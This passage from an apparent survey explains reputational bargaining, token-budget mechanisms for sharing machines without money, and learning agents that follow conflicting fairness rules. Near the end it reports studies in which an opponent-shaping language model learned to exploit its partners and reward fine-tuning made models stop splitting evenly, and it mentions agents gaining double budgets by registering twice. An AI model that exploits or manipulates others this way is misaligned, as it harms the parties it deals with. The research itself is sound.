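A player can exploit this result if its opponent doesn't know how patient it is. In *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (2015) study a player who doesn't know which of two discount rates its opponent has. If obstinate types never change their demands, the uninformed player gets almost exactly what it would get against the more patient type. Suppose the uninformed player's rate is 0.1 and its opponent's is either 0.1 or 0.05. The uninformed player gets about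 1/3 even if its opponent's rate is actually 0.1, although the two would have split evenly had that rate been known.

The chance to walk away can remove the incentive to appear obstinate, a result by Compte and Jehiel (2002) that Pei (2023) sets out in *Lecture 8*. If each player gets 0.45 when either walks away, a rational player who faces a demand for 0.6 would rather leave than accept 0.4. Since nobody concedes to such a demand, a rational player gains nothing by making it, and two equally patient players immediately agree on about half each.

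Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, ran Abreu and Gul's game in a laboratory and built in obstinate types. Subjects imitated these types, as the theory predicts, and the overall pattern of results was qualitatively consistent with the theory.

### Contracts and the power to threaten

Players in Abreu and Gul's model get nothing while they bargain, but a union and a firm can hurt each other during that time. In *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, Abreu and Pearce (2007) let two equally patient players choose actions in every round until one accepts a binding contract offered by the other, which fixes their payoffs for the rest of the game. Each player may be a commitment type with its own demands and way of behaving until the other side agrees.

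As these types become rare, all equilibrium payoffs approach those of a bargaining solution that John Nash proposed in 1953, now known as Nash bargaining with threats. Each player first chooses a threat, the action it will take if they fail to agree. The two threats determine the disagreement payoffs d₁ and d₂. The players then get the payoffs u₁ and u₂ that maximise

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

They know this when they choose their threats, so each tries to improve its own position in the final division.

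Take the union and a normal firm, who share 4 per round in any efficient outcome. The formula gives the union

u = (4 + d_union − d_firm)/2.

The union therefore wants its disagreement payoff to be high relative to the firm's, and the firm wants the opposite. Both choose to be tough, so each would get −2 if they disagreed, and they agree on 2 each. If only the firm might be a commitment type and no contracts were available, the firm could take nearly all of the 4.

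Now suppose the firm has stockpiled goods, so a fight still gives the union −2 but gives the firm 0. Both still threaten to be tough. With these disagreement payoffs, the union gets 1 and the firm gets 3.

The concession rates explain why greedier demands fail. In the original game, suppose the union demands 2 and the firm demands 3, and both are tough while they wait. The firm would get 2 per round by accepting instead of −2, so it loses 4 per round by waiting. It would gain only 1 if the union accepted its demand. With an interest rate r, the union must therefore concede at a rate of 4r to keep the firm willing to wait. By the same calculation, the firm concedes at a rate of 3r. The union builds its reputation faster, so when commitment types are very rare, the firm almost always gives in at the start.

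The stockpile reverses the result. If the union still demands 2 and the firm demands 3, the union concedes at a rate of 2r and the firm at 3r. The union gives in because its rate is lower.

The selected share is therefore fair only when the players' threats are equally strong. The stockpile adds nothing to what the union and firm can produce together, and each can still secure only 0 without a deal. If the Nash rule started from those payoffs of 0, it would give each side 2 in both versions of the game. The firm gets its extra 1 only because it can hurt the union with less harm to itself. Patience has a similar effect in the bargaining without threats, where the less patient player gets the smaller share.

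The contracts are essential to Abreu and Pearce's result. Without them, two players who have revealed that they are rational are back in an ordinary repeated game, where the folk theorem allows many outcomes. A player considering whether to give in then can't be sure what will happen afterwards, whereas a binding contract specifies exactly what that player will get.

### Obstinate players who look alike

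Abreu and Pearce also assume that every commitment type truthfully announces its strategy at the start, while a rational player may announce a strategy it doesn't intend to follow. An opponent therefore knows which commitment type it faces, if it faces one at all. Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*, shows that the prediction can fail without this assumption.

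In Wolitzky's example, a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Nash bargaining with threats gives each player 1. The corresponding commitment type defects, demands 1 and never accepts less. If it is the only possible commitment type, two rational players each get 1 in every equilibrium.

Wolitzky then keeps the total probability of commitment types the same but makes most of them soft. A soft type also defects and demands 1, but it may eventually accept an offer as low as zero. If nine in ten commitment types are soft and the interest rate is 0.1, almost any efficient split that gives each player more than 0.1 becomes possible.

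For example, two rational players might expect to agree on payoffs of 0.3 for the first and 1.7 for the second. In this equilibrium, both prove at the start that they are rational and sign that contract immediately. If the first player instead stays silent and demands 1, the second concludes that the first is a commitment type, and probably a soft one. The second then holds out for 2, because soft types give way just often enough to make waiting worthwhile. It accepts the demand for 1 only after about 23 time units, by which time discounting has reduced the value of that payoff to 0.1. The first player therefore does better to accept 0.3.

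The division thus depends both on which commitment types are possible and on how common the soft ones are compared with the tough ones. Wolitzky's argument still holds if commitment types can prove what they are, because a rational player then can't imitate a type that has proved itself.

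## Sharing one machine with tokens instead of money

In the cases so far, the players had to enforce any division themselves. A computing cluster or a telescope usually has an owner who decides who uses it, but the owner doesn't know who needs it most at a given moment. Users could reveal that by bidding money, but a university may not want to charge its labs for using its machine.

The standard model has T rounds. In each round, an allocator gives one indivisible item, such as an hour on the machine, to one of n agents or to nobody. Each agent privately learns what that round's item is worth to it. This value is a random draw, independent of earlier rounds and of the other agents' values. An agent that doesn't get the item can't save its request for later.

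If the agents' values were known and never changed, they could take turns. *Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* (Igarashi, Lackner and colleagues, 2023) proves that rotation then leaves no envy if the number of rounds is a multiple of the number of agents. But rotation ignores urgency. If ten labs each need the machine one hour in ten, at random, each lab gets it in only a tenth of the hours when it needs it. Asking labs to rate their urgency from 1 to 10 doesn't help much. Labs may interpret a 7 differently or always report 10, as *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (Lin, Onyeze and colleagues, 2026) points out.

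Suppose two labs share a machine for 1,000 hours. In each hour, each lab has an urgent job worth 1 with probability one half, and otherwise a routine job worth 0.2. The allocator gives the hour to whichever lab claims to have an urgent job, tosses a coin if both do, and leaves the machine idle if neither does. If both labs are honest, each gets a total value of about 375. If only one lab claims urgency every hour, it gets 450 and the honest lab gets 250. If both claim urgency every hour, each gets 300. The labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the allocator can't tell a false claim from a true one.

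### Paying with tokens

A budget of artificial currency changes these incentives:

1. Before the first round, each agent gets tokens in proportion to its fair share, the fraction of rounds it is entitled to. An agent with a fair share of α gets αT tokens, so there is one token per round in total.
2. In every round, the agents bid simultaneously, each up to the number of tokens it has left.
3. The highest bidder gets the item and pays its own bid, as in any first-price auction. The others pay nothing.
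4. The allocator destroys the tokens paid. Nobody gets a refill, and leftover tokens are worthless after the last round.

Each of the two labs starts with 500 tokens. Suppose both bid 4/3 tokens whenever they have an urgent job, and a coin toss breaks ties. Each lab then wins about 375 hours and has just enough tokens for them.

If the first lab bids 4/3 in every hour instead, it wins three hours out of four and runs out of tokens halfway through. It has won 375 hours, as before, but they are worth only 225 to it because half of them went to routine jobs. The honest lab wins 125 urgent hours in the first half and all 250 of its urgent hours in the second, when it has no competition, so it still gets 375. Even though nobody has detected the lie, it leaves the first lab 150 worse off and does not hurt the honest lab.

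This works because urgency changes from hour to hour. The budget acts much like the limit on skipped investments in Escobar and Llanes's example, because each false claim uses up tokens the lab could have used for a later urgent job.

### Ideal utility

To judge how well an agent does, researchers compare its payoff with its ideal utility, which is what it would get without competition if it could take its best rounds up to its fair share. If V is the agent's value in a round and ρ(V) is the probability that it gets the item at that value, its ideal utility per round is the maximum of

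E[V · ρ(V)], subject to E[ρ(V)] ≤ α.

*Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025) credits this benchmark to Artur Gorokh, Siddhartha Banerjee and Krishnamurthy Iyer. The benchmark depends only on the agent's own values and fair share. As with the Nash rule, the units in which an agent measures value don't matter, so the allocator never has to compare one lab's values with another's.

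Now suppose routine jobs are worth nothing, so each of the two labs simply wants the machine in half the hours. Its ideal is to get every hour it wants, which is worth 0.5 per hour on average. In a quarter of the hours neither lab wants the machine, in half of them exactly one does, and in the remaining quarter they clash. If a fair coin settles the clashes, each lab gets

1/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8

of all hours, or 75 per cent of its ideal. No rule can give both labs more than this, because their ideals add up to 1 per hour and somebody wants the machine in only three quarters of the hours.

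When n agents each want the item with probability 1/n, the highest fraction they can all get is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. This is 70 per cent for three agents and 65 per cent for ten, and it approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, as n grows. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Allocation via Dynamic Max-min Fairness* (Fikioris, Banerjee and Tardos, 2023) uses this example to prove that no mechanism can guarantee every agent a fraction larger than 1 − 1/e for all possible values.

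### What an agent can secure whatever the others do

The labs in the token example did well partly because nobody was trying to hurt them. A robust guarantee is a fraction of an agent's ideal utility that the agent can secure through its own strategy whatever the others do, even if they give up their own payoffs to block it. If every agent has such a strategy, each gets at least that fraction in any equilibrium, because an agent getting less could do better by switching to that strategy.

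Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer showed in 2021 that an agent can secure half of its ideal utility by bidding a fixed amount in its best rounds. Suppose one lab among many has a small fair share α and bids 2 tokens whenever it wants the machine, which happens in a fraction α of the rounds. Its rivals have almost T tokens between them, so they can outbid it in at most about T/2 rounds. They don't know in advance which rounds it wants, so they can block only about half of those. The lab has αT tokens, which is enough to win the other half.

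No other fixed bid does better for a lab with a small share. If it bids more than 2, it runs out of tokens before it has won half the rounds it wants, and if it bids less, its rivals can afford to block more than half. (With only two equally entitled labs, the rival has fewer tokens, and the same arithmetic gives 2/3 for a fixed bid of 1.5.)

*Online Resource Sharing* (Lin, Hall and colleagues, 2025) improves the guarantee to 2 − √2 (about 59 per cent) by making the bid unpredictable. In each round when it wants the machine, the lab bids a random amount, with every amount between 0 and 1 + √2 (about 2.41) tokens equally likely.

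Suppose the rivals bid some amount b between 1 and 2.41 in every round. They beat the lab with probability b/2.41 while their tokens last, but they run out after a fraction 1/b of the game. The fraction of wanted rounds that they take from the lab is

b/2.41 × 1/b = 1/2.41,

or about 41 per cent, whatever b is. A higher bid wins more of the contested rounds but leaves the rivals without tokens sooner, and the two effects cancel exactly.

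If the rivals bid less than 1, the lab wins more often and may itself run out of tokens, but it still gets at least 2/(2.41 + b) of the rounds it wants. That is 83 per cent when b is 0, 69 per cent when b is 0.5 and 59 per cent when b is 1. With a top bid of 2.41, both calculations give the same answer for b = 1. A narrower range of bids would let the rivals block more rounds, and a wider one would make the lab spend too quickly. The full proof also covers rivals who vary their bids in response to earlier rounds, which gains them a negligible amount in a long game.

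The guarantee holds for any distribution of values, because *Online Resource Sharing* proves that the worst case is an agent that wants the item with probability exactly α. An agent with more varied values can treat the fraction α of rounds it values most as "wanted" and the rest as worthless.

Random bids also work better when no agent is hostile. In simulations with 2 to 30 agents and 100,000 rounds, agents got about half their ideal utility when they all bid a fixed 2 tokens. When they all bid randomly, they got close to a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of it, where n is the number of agents. This is the most that any allocation could give them all.

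### From 59 per cent to the limit

*Online Resource Sharing* also shows that an agent in this auction can't secure more than 60 per cent in the worst case if it draws all its bids from one fixed distribution. Later work exceeded this limit by changing either the auction or the bids.

In *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (Lin, Fikioris and colleagues, 2025), each agent either requests the item or doesn't, instead of bidding, and the allocator picks one of the requesters at random. If k agents request the item, the winner pays 8/3 × k/(k + 1) tokens, which is 1.33 for a sole requester, 1.78 for two and close to 2.67 for many.

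At this price, rivals pay for blocking the lab in proportion to the harm they do. If k rivals request a round that the lab also wants, the lab loses with probability k/(k + 1). In the far more common rounds when the lab doesn't want the item, the same k rivals together pay 8/3 times k/(k + 1) tokens. Since they have about T tokens between them, they can take at most 3/8 of the rounds the lab wants, which leaves it 62.5 per cent. The factor 8/3 is also low enough for the lab to secure the same 62.5 per cent if it runs out of tokens itself.

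Requesting exactly the best fraction α of rounds isn't an equilibrium at these prices, because the agents would have tokens left over. If the agents have equal fair shares, raising the prices by about 2 per cent fixes this. Each agent then gets at least 63 per cent in equilibrium, and can still secure about 61 per cent if the others depart from it.

*A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (Csóka, 2026) keeps the original auction but has the agent adjust its bids to the number of rounds left and its share of the remaining tokens. Suppose each of the two labs still has 500 tokens and one spends 100 to block the other. The blocked lab now holds 500 of the 900 remaining tokens, or 56 per cent instead of 50, and can bid more aggressively. A lab that always draws its bids from the same distribution doesn't take advantage of its larger share.

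In the two-lab example, Csóka's formula has each lab start with random bids between 0 and about 1.86 tokens. Over a long game, each lab can secure about 75 per cent of its ideal utility, as much as it would get if both reported honestly and a fair coin settled ties. As the number of agents grows, the worst-case guarantee approaches 1 − 1/e of ideal utility, so a selfish or hostile rival can no longer push an agent below what a fully informed allocator could guarantee everyone.

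Csóka uses the term "fair floor" for the amount that an agent can secure. For one of n equally entitled agents, it is the payoff the agent would get if it shared the machine with n − 1 others whose values followed the same distribution as its own, and the machine always went to whoever valued it most. How close the fair floor is to the agent's ideal utility depends on the distribution of its values. If one of two agents has values spread evenly between 0 and 1, its ideal utility is 0.375 per round and its fair floor is 1/3, or 89 per cent of the ideal. No allocation rule could give every agent more than 1.283 times its fair floor, which limits how much the agents can collectively lose in any equilibrium.

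### Goods that several agents can use at once

Telescope data can be useful to many labs at the same time. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends token budgets to goods that agents can share but that the allocator can provide only in a limited number of rounds. The allocator can also exclude an agent, for instance by delaying its access to the data.

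Sharing gives labs a reason to understate their interest. Suppose each observation costs 1 token. The allocator makes the observation if the labs' reported values add up to at least 1, and each lab pays in proportion to its report. If two labs report 0.8 and 0.6, they pay 0.57 and 0.43. If the second lab reports 0.2 instead, the observation still takes place and that lab pays 0.2 rather than 0.43.

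Onyeze and colleagues therefore build on cost-sharing rules that make honest reporting each lab's best strategy in a single round. In a well-known rule of this kind, the allocator finds the largest group whose members are all willing to pay an equal share of the cost, and excludes everyone else. With true values of 0.8 and 0.6, each lab pays 0.5. If the second lab reports 0.2, it loses access, and the observation doesn't happen because the first lab won't pay the whole token. The rule also prevents some worthwhile observations. If the true values are 0.9 and 0.4, they add up to more than the cost, but the second lab won't pay half and the first won't pay the whole token.

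In each round, an agent bids its true value divided by a constant, which is chosen so that its tokens last until the final round. Onyeze and colleagues describe this as a natural strategy for automated bidders. They prove that it can form an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent gains much by switching to another strategy, even a more complicated one.

Ideal utility doesn't extend naturally to shared goods, because an agent can benefit from rounds that others help to fund. Onyeze and colleagues use the core instead. An outcome is in the core if no group of agents could make every member better off by taking the rounds its combined fair share entitles it to. The equilibrium approximates the core with a factor of 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, where zero would mean an exact core outcome. The factor is 0.5 for two agents and about 1.9 for ten.

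This result is weaker than a robust guarantee because it depends on the other agents playing the equilibrium too. If they bid too aggressively and run out of tokens early, an agent may do best to bid aggressively as well, because it will soon have nobody to share costs with.

### The allocator, the shares and collusion

All of these mechanisms need an allocator that the agents trust to run the rounds honestly and keep correct accounts. This allocator has more power than a mediator that agents choose for themselves, because it controls the machine. Somebody must also set the fair shares before the rounds begin, for example by deciding whether a lab with twice as many researchers deserves twice as many tokens, whereas in the bargaining models patience and threats determined the shares. The allocator must also check identities, because a software agent that could register under two names and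 get a full budget for each would double its share.

Collusion does limited damage because the robust guarantees already allow for it. The proof in *Online Resource Sharing* treats all the rivals as a single player who holds all their tokens and wants only to hurt the agent. This is accurate enough in a first-price auction, since the agent only has to beat the highest rival bid, and a rival who wins pays exactly that bid. Even rivals who secretly passed tokens to each other couldn't do more harm than this single player.

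Labs can still benefit from colluding despite the guarantees. Two labs that agree never to bid against each other can make their tokens last longer. A third lab may then win fewer rounds than it would under ordinary competition, though it can still secure its guaranteed minimum.

### Bursts, long jobs and jobs that can wait

The agent's protection depends on its rivals not knowing when it will want the item. If its demand comes in bursts, they can predict when it will want the item from its recent bids.

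Suppose a lab has a fair share of 10 per cent in a game of 1,000 rounds and bids 1.9 tokens in each of the 100 rounds it wants. Its rivals have 900 tokens, enough to outbid it in about 474 rounds. If the rounds it wants come at random, the rivals block about 47 of them and the lab gets the other 53. Suppose instead that the rounds come in five runs of 20, and the rivals know how long a run lasts. Once the lab wins the first round of a run, the rivals outbid it in the next 19. They block 95 of the 100 rounds for about 180 tokens and have 720 left for their own jobs.

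Fikioris and colleagues study this problem under a rule without tokens that gives the item to the requesting agent that has won least often relative to its fair share. Under this rule, an agent with independent values can secure a fraction 1/(2 − α) of its ideal utility. For dependent values, they use a number γ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that past rounds don't help predict future ones. In the worst case, an agent can't secure more than γ/(1 + γ) of its ideal utility, which is 9 per cent when γ is 0.1.

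An agent can limit the damage by requesting the item less often than its fair share allows, which gives its rivals less to learn from and secures it a fraction proportional to γ. If it requests the item in every round that ranks in its most valuable fraction α, it is guaranteed only a fraction proportional to γ², because rivals can block its valuable rounds and leave it the poor ones. Csóka notes that the proof of the fair floor for token auctions fails when values depend on the past, because the agent would also have to track what its rivals have inferred.

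Long jobs cause a different problem, because a lab that can reserve the machine for many rounds may win a long reservation with very few tokens in a quiet round and block urgent jobs that arrive later. Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos (2023) solve this in *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* by setting a minimum bid of 2 tokens per round for any reservation longer than one round. Each agent can then secure half of its ideal utility. The paper also proves that no mechanism can guarantee every agent more than half when jobs can be long.

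Sharing is easier when jobs can wait. In the two-lab example, the labs clash in a quarter of the hours and leave the machine idle in another quarter. If the loser of a clash could run its job in an idle hour, the machine could serve nearly all the jobs. Lin, Onyeze and colleagues show that as waiting jobs become less likely to expire, each agent can secure a fraction of its ideal utility that approaches 100 per cent in a long game, even if all the others collude.

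In this mechanism, each of n agents reports how many of its waiting jobs are among the best 1/n of its jobs, and the allocator picks at random among the agents that report at least one. For every pair of agents, the allocator keeps an account of how much one agent's reports have reduced the service the other could expect. An agent that exceeds a limit has to report zero jobs until its account recovers. Honest reports are sometimes higher than expected and sometimes lower, so honest agents rarely reach the limit. This again requires new jobs to arrive independently over time. A long burst of real work looks the same in the accounts as a series of false claims, and could push an honest lab over the limit.

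## Learning agents that follow different fairness rules

Labs that share a computing cluster are all subject to the allocator's rule, but agents trained by different companies may each follow their own. The matching game from the first section, which Stastny and colleagues call an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, shows the problem. The utilitarian rule favours B (worth 4 to one agent and 1 to the other), the egalitarian rule favours S (worth 2 to each), and the Nash rule favours a fair coin flip between them. Agents with different rules can therefore fail to match and get nothing.

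The problem comes from the asymmetric payoffs. If B gave the players 3 and 2 and S gave them 2 and 3, choosing between B and S with a shared coin toss would give each player 2.5 on average, and every welfare function that treats the players symmetrically would select it. In 2021, Stastny and colleagues studied how agents cope when no such obvious compromise exists, testing two training methods that reliably produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

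### Two methods for training cooperative agents

A naive learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the world and adjusts its own policy to earn more. Two naive learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, propose a method known as LOLA, in which an agent also takes into account how its policy will affect what its partner learns next. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two policies and V₁ is the first agent's payoff, a naive learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), while a LOLA agent tries to increase

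V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the step its partner is about to take to raise its own payoff.

In the contractor example from the first section, suppose firm B bids high on half of the contracts at random. Firm A bids high with probability r after a high bid from B, and bids low otherwise. If r is 0.2, B earns more by bidding high less often, so it learns to undercut.

Each unit increase in r immediately reduces A's payoff by 0.75, so a naive A lowers r. But each unit increase also raises B's gain from bidding high by 3, and each unit of B's willingness to bid high adds 3.6 to A's payoff. If B learns in steps of size η, this second effect adds 3 × 3.6 × η, or 10.8η, to A's payoff. That exceeds 0.75 when η is more than about 0.07, and a LOLA agent then raises r. Once r passes 1/3, B starts learning to bid high. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of LOLA agents mostly arrived at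 tit-for-tat this way.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, build tit-for-tat into the agent instead. Their method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, is meant for games where cooperation is a long sequence of moves rather than a single labelled action:

1. Before meeting its partner, the agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises the sum of both payoffs and a selfish policy to fall back on.
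2. During play, it estimates how much more its partner gains from each move than it would have gained from the cooperative one, and keeps a running total.
3. If the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for just long enough to cost the partner more than it gained. It then cooperates again.

Because the agent counts gains rather than moves, it doesn't punish a partner who cooperates in an unfamiliar but equivalent way. However, Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that every cooperative policy divides the payoffs identically, and they leave open how agents should choose among different divisions. Stastny and colleagues address this by letting the cooperative policy maximise any chosen welfare function. They also replace the selfish fallback with a policy that minimises the partner's reward.

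### How two fair-minded agents come to punish each other

Agents that follow different fairness rules can claim the same hours, as the trading and rendering agents that share a server might. The trading agent follows the utilitarian rule, which gives it the day, worth 0.8 to it, and gives the rendering agent the night, worth 0.5 to that agent. The rendering agent follows the egalitarian rule, which also gives it about 23 per cent of the day hours, so that each agent receives 0.615. Both agents therefore run jobs during those day hours. Suppose that running jobs at the same time slows both agents down, so that each gets only 40 per cent of the hour's value.

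By the egalitarian rule, the trading agent is taking 0.074 a day that doesn't belong to it. By the utilitarian rule, the rendering agent is taking 0.046. If both tolerate a total of 0.1, the following happens:

- After two days, the trading agent's total stands at 0.148. The rendering agent punishes it on day 3 by running jobs round the clock.
- This earns the rendering agent 0.2 more than the utilitarian rule allows, which brings its own total to 0.29. The trading agent responds by running jobs at night as well, and needs three days to cancel out the gain.
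- The rendering agent returns to its plan on day 4, finds its partner using the night hours, and punishes again on day 5. Both now run jobs round the clock and get 0.4 each.

If neither had punished, they would have received about 0.69 and 0.55 even with conflicting rules. Each agent followed a defensible rule, and each had evidence that its partner was cheating. More patience or better monitoring wouldn't help, because the agents agree on what happened but disagree on who was entitled to the hours.

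### The experiments

Stastny and colleagues compared self-play, in which agents play the partners they trained with, and cross-play, in which agents meet for the first time after training. They used the matching game, the prisoner's dilemma and two versions of the Coin Game. In the original Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points.

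The asymmetric version has two kinds of coin. Both agents must reach a Cooperation coin together to collect it, and one of them always gains more. Only the agent of the matching colour can collect a Disagreement coin. Always collecting Cooperation coins gives the highest total reward. A rule that also penalises inequality lets the agent who gains less occasionally take a Disagreement coin.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents that had never played each other typically cooperated. In the asymmetric games, they did slightly worse than in self-play if they followed the same fairness rule and much worse if their rules differed.

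LOLA has no welfare function to set, but its agents can also learn incompatible rules. In the matching game, some training runs settled on B and others on S. Both outcomes are efficient for agents trained together, but an agent from a B run fails to coordinate with one from an S run. The rule an agent learns is an accident of training, and its owner might not know which one it learned. In the asymmetric Coin Game, LOLA agents nearly always learned a roughly egalitarian division, so pairing agents from different runs lowered their payoffs only slightly.

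The tit-for-tat agents fail in different ways in the two asymmetric games. In the matching game, a partner gains nothing by insisting on the other option, so the running total never rises and the agents continue at zero without reacting. In the Coin Game, they mistake a partner's use of the other fairness rule for cheating and punish it.

The table gives the scores of tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric Coin Game. They score 0 if cooperation fails and 1 if they achieve the best possible result under whichever rule rates their play more highly. The last row and column cover agents that accept both rules.

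| One player's rule | Other player: utilitarian | Other player: inequality-averse | Other player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same two rules score 0.12 or 0.92 depending on which player follows which rule. This is probably because only the player who gains less from Cooperation coins has anything extra to claim. If that player is the utilitarian, it never takes the Disagreement coins its partner would allow, so the partner has nothing to punish.

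Stastny and colleagues discarded utilitarian runs in the matching game that had learned the egalitarian outcome, and LOLA runs in the Coin Game in which neither agent learned to collect coins. The reported scores therefore measure how much agents lose when they disagree, not how often they disagree. The agents were also small networks that knew each other's rewards, and real negotiators seldom have that information.

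### Accepting more than one rule

Stastny and colleagues call a policy norm-adaptive if it can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their version of tit-for-tat starts with one norm from a list. When the other player makes an unexpected move, it checks whether another norm on the list would explain the move. If so, it draws a new norm at random. Otherwise, it punishes the move.

In the matching game, two agents that both list the utilitarian and egalitarian rules agree on half of their draws, so they fail once on average before coordinating. With n rules that all recommend different actions, the average is n − 1 failures. Agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common. In the Coin Game, making just one agent adaptive raised the score of the worst pairing from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player adapted.

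The drawback is that a flexible agent always ends up following a stubborn partner's rule. For an owner choosing which agent to deploy in the matching game, the long-run payoffs are as follows, ignoring the failed attempts at the start:

| | Player 2 insists on S | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 insists on B | 0 and 0 | 4 and 1 |
| Player 1 accepts either | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1.5 |

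Each owner does best to deploy an agent that insists on its own fairness rule if the other owner's agent is flexible, and a flexible agent if the other's insists. This moves the bargaining problem from the game to the choice of agent. If neither owner knows what the other will deploy, there is an equilibrium in which each chooses an insistent agent a third of the time. In one pairing in nine, both agents then insist and get nothing for ever. An agent that can't change its rule has the same advantage as the obstinate "commitment types" in bargaining theory, which rational bargainers imitate.

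No policy design avoids this problem entirely. Suppose player 1's policy reaches an efficient outcome against every reasonable partner. It must then accept S against a player 2 who insists on S. Player 2 gets 2 from S and only 1 from B, so a player 2 who knows the policy will always insist. Stastny and colleagues state more generally that when both agents follow equilibrium policies for the rules they prefer, neither can get more than it would have received under the other's rule. In the matching game, player 1 can therefore get at most 2 and player 2 at most 1, and without some way to coordinate they both get zero. An agent can do better against stubborn partners only by giving up its equilibrium policy, which lets others exploit it.

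Later experiments with language models support the same conclusion. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trains one model to influence how another learns, much as LOLA does, and the influencing model exploited its partner in all three games tested. In two of them, partners that began more cooperative ended worse off. The influencing model had to cooperate for longer with partners that began by defecting before it could exploit them. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) conjectures that people, too, may rationally bargain harder once they realise they are negotiating with a model that readily concedes.

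Stastny and colleagues hoped that future agents would discuss which principle to apply instead of switching between rules on a fixed list. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) sets up a debate of this kind between language-model agents. The agents retrieve passages from philosophical texts that support opposing ethical frameworks, and together they divide a resource, although no division satisfies every welfare function. These agents can be manipulated in a different way, because someone who tampers with the retrieved texts can bias the argument. The effect was stronger with several agents than with one.

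An agent's rule may also change after its owner has chosen it. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) reviews earlier bargaining studies in which fine-tuning a model for reward made it stop splitting evenly. It concludes that training alone can't guarantee fairness and a separate mechanism should enforce it while the agent negotiates.

### The same rule, different beliefs

Agents can fail to cooperate even when their owners agree on a welfare function, because many pairs of strategies may maximise the same function. For example, two agents may both have learned to take turns on a machine, but each may have learned to go first. This could be one reason agents in the experiments did slightly worse with strangers that followed the same rule than with their training partners.

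Private information adds a further difficulty, the prior selection problem. A prior is the probability an agent assigns to each of its partner's possible types before they interact. Suppose a buyer values an item at 10, and only the seller knows whether its cost is 2 or 6. The seller could always claim the higher cost, so the agents' owners agree that the price should split the expected gain equally, regardless of the true cost. If the buyer's agent learned in a market where three quarters of sellers have the low cost, it expects a cost of 3 and considers 6.5 fair. If the seller's agent learned in a market with the opposite proportions, it expects a buyer to assume a cost of 5 and considers 7.5 fair. Both agents apply the agreed rule honestly, but to each, the other's price looks like an attempt to take more than half of the gain.

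Differing estimates have worse consequences when agents make threats. Suppose the target loses 20 if it gives in to a threat and 100 if the threat is carried out. It gives in only if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the threat is real. A threatener that expects the target to estimate this chance at 50 per cent commits itself to the threat. If the target's estimate is actually 10 per cent, the target refuses and the threat is carried out, which neither agent wanted. A shared estimate would prevent this, because the target would give in if the estimate were above 20 per cent, and the threatener wouldn't commit if it were below.

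The agents can't just average the estimates they report, because the target would gain by understating its own. Their owners could instead agree on a formula that computes a common estimate from evidence both agents can see. This takes less coordination than designing the agents together, but the owners still have to agree on the formula before a dispute begins.

### Joining a population with its own conventions

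Most research on cooperation with unfamiliar partners doesn't involve conflicting goals. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that the partners usually differ only in their style of play. For example, *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) tests agents with new partners in games where both receive the same reward, so they have nothing to divide. By contrast, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trains self-interested agents against a varied set of partners. The agents learn to adapt to a new partner during play and to cooperate, without LOLA's built-in assumptions about how that partner learns.

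The variety of partners an agent needs to see depends on how arbitrary their conventions are. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2025) studies this question for an AI agent that joins an existing population, such as an assistant to a hospital's surgeons. Each member of the population has a private type. An experienced surgeon might prefer to work fast, and an inexperienced one to be cautious. The agent has records of members working together, including their types, but doesn't know the type of its next partner.

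Loftin and colleagues call a population socially intelligent if its members meet two conditions, apart from small errors:

- They are consistent. Over the whole game, each member does about as well as the best single action in hindsight would have done, whatever its partner does.
- They are compatible. Any two members do about as well as in some equilibrium of the stage game that no other equilibrium improves on.

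This is a modest kind of intelligence, since even a population that always defects in a single prisoner's dilemma has it, because mutual defection is that game's only equilibrium.

The newcomer aims to keep its altruistic regret low, meaning the difference between what its partner would get in the partner's least favourable efficient equilibrium and what the partner actually gets. In the matching game, that equilibrium is B for player 2, so a newcomer that always plays B as player 1 and leaves its partner with a payoff of 1 has no altruistic regret. This measure avoids the dispute over fairness because either player's preferred outcome counts as a success.

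Consistency alone isn't enough for a newcomer to learn from. Suppose each player's payoff depends only on what the other does. The partner then has no reason to reveal its type through its own choices, and the newcomer can only guess which action would help the partner. Half of these guesses may be wrong, however many records the newcomer has.

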